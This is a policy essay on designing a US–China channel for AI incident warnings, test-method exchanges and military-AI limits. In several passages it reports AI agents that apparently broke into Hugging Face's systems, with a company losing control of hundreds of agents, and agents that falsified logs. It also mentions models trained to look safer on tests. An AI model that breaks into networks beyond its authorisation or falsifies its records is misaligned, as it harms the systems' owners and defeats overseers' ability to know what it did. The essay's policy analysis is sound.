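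Another difference is that private firms hold much of the knowledge. Siegfried Hecker ran a government laboratory, so he knew what was in it when he spoke to his Russian counterparts. American officials may have to learn about a dangerous AI incident from the company responsible, and the company may not know either. OpenAI says it took a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended to discover that its own agents had likely carried it out. If the target had been a Chinese ministry, Washington could have told Beijing very little during that week. A firm that does know may keep quiet for fear of lawsuits or losing customers.

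Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, therefore argues that both governments first need domestic rules that make major AI companies report serious incidents (VOA). The existing rules fit this purpose poorly. A California law that took effect in January 2026 gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Chinese rules from November 2025 require network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, but do not specifically address the behaviour of AI agents.

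Private ownership also makes honest explanations harder to believe. Chinese officials may doubt that an American company could lose control of hundreds of AI agents without its government being involved. Americans have similar doubts about Chinese companies, because the Communist Party can give those companies orders.

### Warning of incidents

Warnings require less trust than anything else the two governments have discussed. Each side has to believe that the other wants to avoid an accidental conflict and that its warnings are usually true. Even hostile governments can have this kind of predictability. Russia and the United States have kept notifying each other of missile launches even when their relations were much worse than US–China relations are today. China's record is less encouraging. It has left military calls unanswered, and in January 2020 it withheld from its own public what it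 knew about the spread of COVID-19. It seems reasonable to expect prompt warnings when the sender is itself afraid, and late or partial ones when the facts would embarrass it.

A government that deliberately launched a cyberattack could claim that its AI agents had escaped, so a message saying "this was an accident" is weak evidence by itself. Naval collisions mostly do not raise this problem. Suppose that Chinese officials find American AI agents in a power company's network and think an accident and an attack are equally likely. Suppose also that Washington would send a warning after 90% of accidents and, as a cover story, after 60% of attacks. A warning would raise the officials' estimate of the chance of an accident only from 50% to 60%.

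The warning would be stronger evidence of an accident if it came with a record of what the agents had done and instructions for shutting them out, because an attacker would seldom want to give up its access to the network. If Washington would still provide these after 90% of accidents but after only 10% of attacks, the belief that the incident was an accident would rise to 0.9.

A warning would be most convincing if it concerned a break-in that the victim had not yet noticed, because the government sending it would embarrass itself and give up access that a hostile state would want to keep. But the agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified logs, so even an honest government might pass on an inaccurate record.

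### Exchanging test methods

Because a warning comes after something has already gone wrong, Gilad Abiri argues in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. Bessent has said he expects the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

Some AI safety tests require more trust to share than others. Describing how to check whether a model obeys an order to stop reveals little sensitive information. Questions that test whether a model can help someone design a pathogen are more sensitive, because they may point to dangerous knowledge, and a developer who has seen them can train a model to appear safer than it is. A government that shares such questions has to trust its rival not to misuse them.

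The closest precedent is the American and Chinese weapons laboratories' joint demonstration near Beijing in 1998, which succeeded technically, but the spying scandal still ended the exchange. The later reactor conversions attracted less suspicion because they had nothing to do with either country's weapons. An equally harmless subject is harder to find in AI, because the same model may tutor children and find weaknesses in military software.

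Each country's institutions also make cooperation harder. The US government's AI testing centre is part of the Commerce Department, which also writes the chip restrictions. In September 2025 the centre published an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek that judged its models less capable and less secure than American ones. Even if the evaluation was sound, Chinese officials could understandably see the centre as part of the competition. China spreads its AI safety work across several institutes. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that agreement between leaders produces "a channel rather than a process" unless there are agencies able to evaluate models and define thresholds.

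Swapping methods that researchers have already published would be useful practice but would reveal almost nothing about intentions. A government would send a more credible signal by sharing the failures of its country's most advanced model before release, because the rival could still exploit that information. The company that owned the model would have to agree, and its lawyers would probably object.

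### Agreeing limits

An agreement to limit AI requires more trust than a warning system does, unless each side can check what the other is doing. American and Soviet inspectors could count missiles under the INF Treaty, but the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union broke it. A promise to keep humans in control of military AI is closer to the Biological Weapons Convention, because it would be hard to verify. An inspector in a command centre would see an officer at a screen, but could not easily tell whether she was making a decision or approving whatever the machine suggested.

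The understanding Bessent described is also vague. It is unclear, as an article on Centrum.cz points out, whether a commander could approve a whole operation or someone would have to confirm each strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the two governments have not said what makes an operation "major" or how they would monitor compliance. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's military wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its opponents. He warned that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. American commanders would face the same pressure, and each side's fear that the other will move faster gives it a reason to automate more.

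The 2024 nuclear statement was easier because it covered one rare decision that leaders already want to keep for themselves. Similar agreements may be possible where a limit matches what both governments would do anyway. Such agreements can still prevent misunderstandings, but are weak evidence of good intentions. For the same reason, Trump's "joint guardrails" are hard to interpret. At the Shenzhen summit, he had declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation".

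A government would give stronger evidence of its intentions by accepting a limit that put it at a disadvantage. For example, it could withdraw an autonomous weapon its forces already use, publish detailed rules that its own officers dislike, or let the other side's observers watch how officers approve strikes during an exercise.

### Building strategic trust

A few meetings about AI are very unlikely to create strategic trust between Washington and Beijing if about twenty-five years of nuclear security work did not create it between Washington and Moscow. The AI talks involve less contact than the nuclear work did, and their subject is closer to the centre of the rivalry.

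Governments also learn about each other from hostile acts, including some that require sacrifice. American chip controls cost American companies sales, so Chinese leaders can take them as serious evidence that Washington wants to slow China down. A dialogue in which the United States gives up almost nothing is poor evidence to the contrary. Bessent's defenders would reply that the controls are a precaution against a rival whose models are already being used in cyberattacks. The controls are consistent with both readings, so talks alone will not settle the question.

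Stronger signals would include the United States relaxing a chip restriction that it believed was working, China letting foreign inspectors into its largest AI data centres, or either country delaying an important model on safety grounds while its rival pressed ahead. Each would be informative because it would give up ground in the competition, but that also makes it unlikely. Even these signals would concern only AI. The broader test is whether either government becomes less guarded on an unrelated issue such as Taiwan, which Xi raised with Trump in Shenzhen at the same meeting as AI safety.

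The dialogue could still correct some mistaken beliefs. An American official may think Chinese developers ignore safety, and a Chinese official may think American talk of safety is only an excuse for export controls. If either official is wrong, detailed discussion between specialists could show it.

### How to design a channel for distrustful governments

Equal duties would help avoid the resentment that turned Russia against American nuclear aid. Each side could propose half of the agenda, host every other meeting and report on its own country's models under the same rules. Delegations should also match, unlike in Geneva, with each including engineers and an official able to make commitments. Even under the same rules, the United States may have more incidents to report if its systems are more advanced and more widely used, and some members of Congress will call the extra disclosure a gift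 to China.

The two governments also have to decide what is serious enough to report. A threshold that is too low would bury the staff in trivial messages, and one that is too high would leave the line unused. The analysts who spoke to VOA suggested different triggers, which could be combined in one scheme:

| What happens | Whose suggestion | Who might handle it |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent enters computers in the other country without permission | Triolo | Technical duty staff |
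| An AI system causes serious physical or economic harm, for example at a hospital | Chan | Technical staff and senior officials |
| An incident affects nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure | Melanie Sisson of Brookings | The two leaders, quickly |

All three triggers depend on what the system has done, which people can often see within hours. Finding out why the system did it may take weeks, so the sender should be allowed to say in the first message that it does not yet know the cause.

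A line used only in emergencies may fail in one. American and Chinese duty staff could follow the example of the Washington–Moscow hotline and the Incidents at Sea reviews by exchanging test messages daily and discussing minor cases monthly. They would also need standing permission to acknowledge a warning and answer a fixed list of questions without first consulting their leaders. Beijing may find that permission the hardest to grant, judging by the unanswered calls of 2001.

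Triolo thinks the channel's durability will depend on how it protects sensitive information. A warning can include which computers the agents reached, when, and how to block the agents, but leave out how the model works. Even this may reveal a software flaw that the recipient could use against others. Since 2021 China has required companies to report newly found flaws in their products to the government within 48 hours, and Western researchers say its intelligence services get access to them. American agencies also keep some flaws secret for their own use. The two sides could agree to describe a flaw only once a fix is available, unless the danger is immediate.

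They could also protect records without disclosing them in full. When an incident begins, the sender could share a cryptographic hash of its logs, a short code that would no longer match the logs if anyone altered them. It could release only the relevant parts and keep the rest in case of a later dispute. A hash would not help if the agents had already falsified the logs, so investigators would need copies that the agents could not reach.

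Finally, the channel would be safer outside the trade talks, with its own staff and a fixed calendar. Beijing could still suspend it, as it did the talks on safety at sea in 2022, when it had little to lose by doing so. It would lose more by suspending an AI channel through which the United States regularly told it about American AI agents inside Chinese networks.
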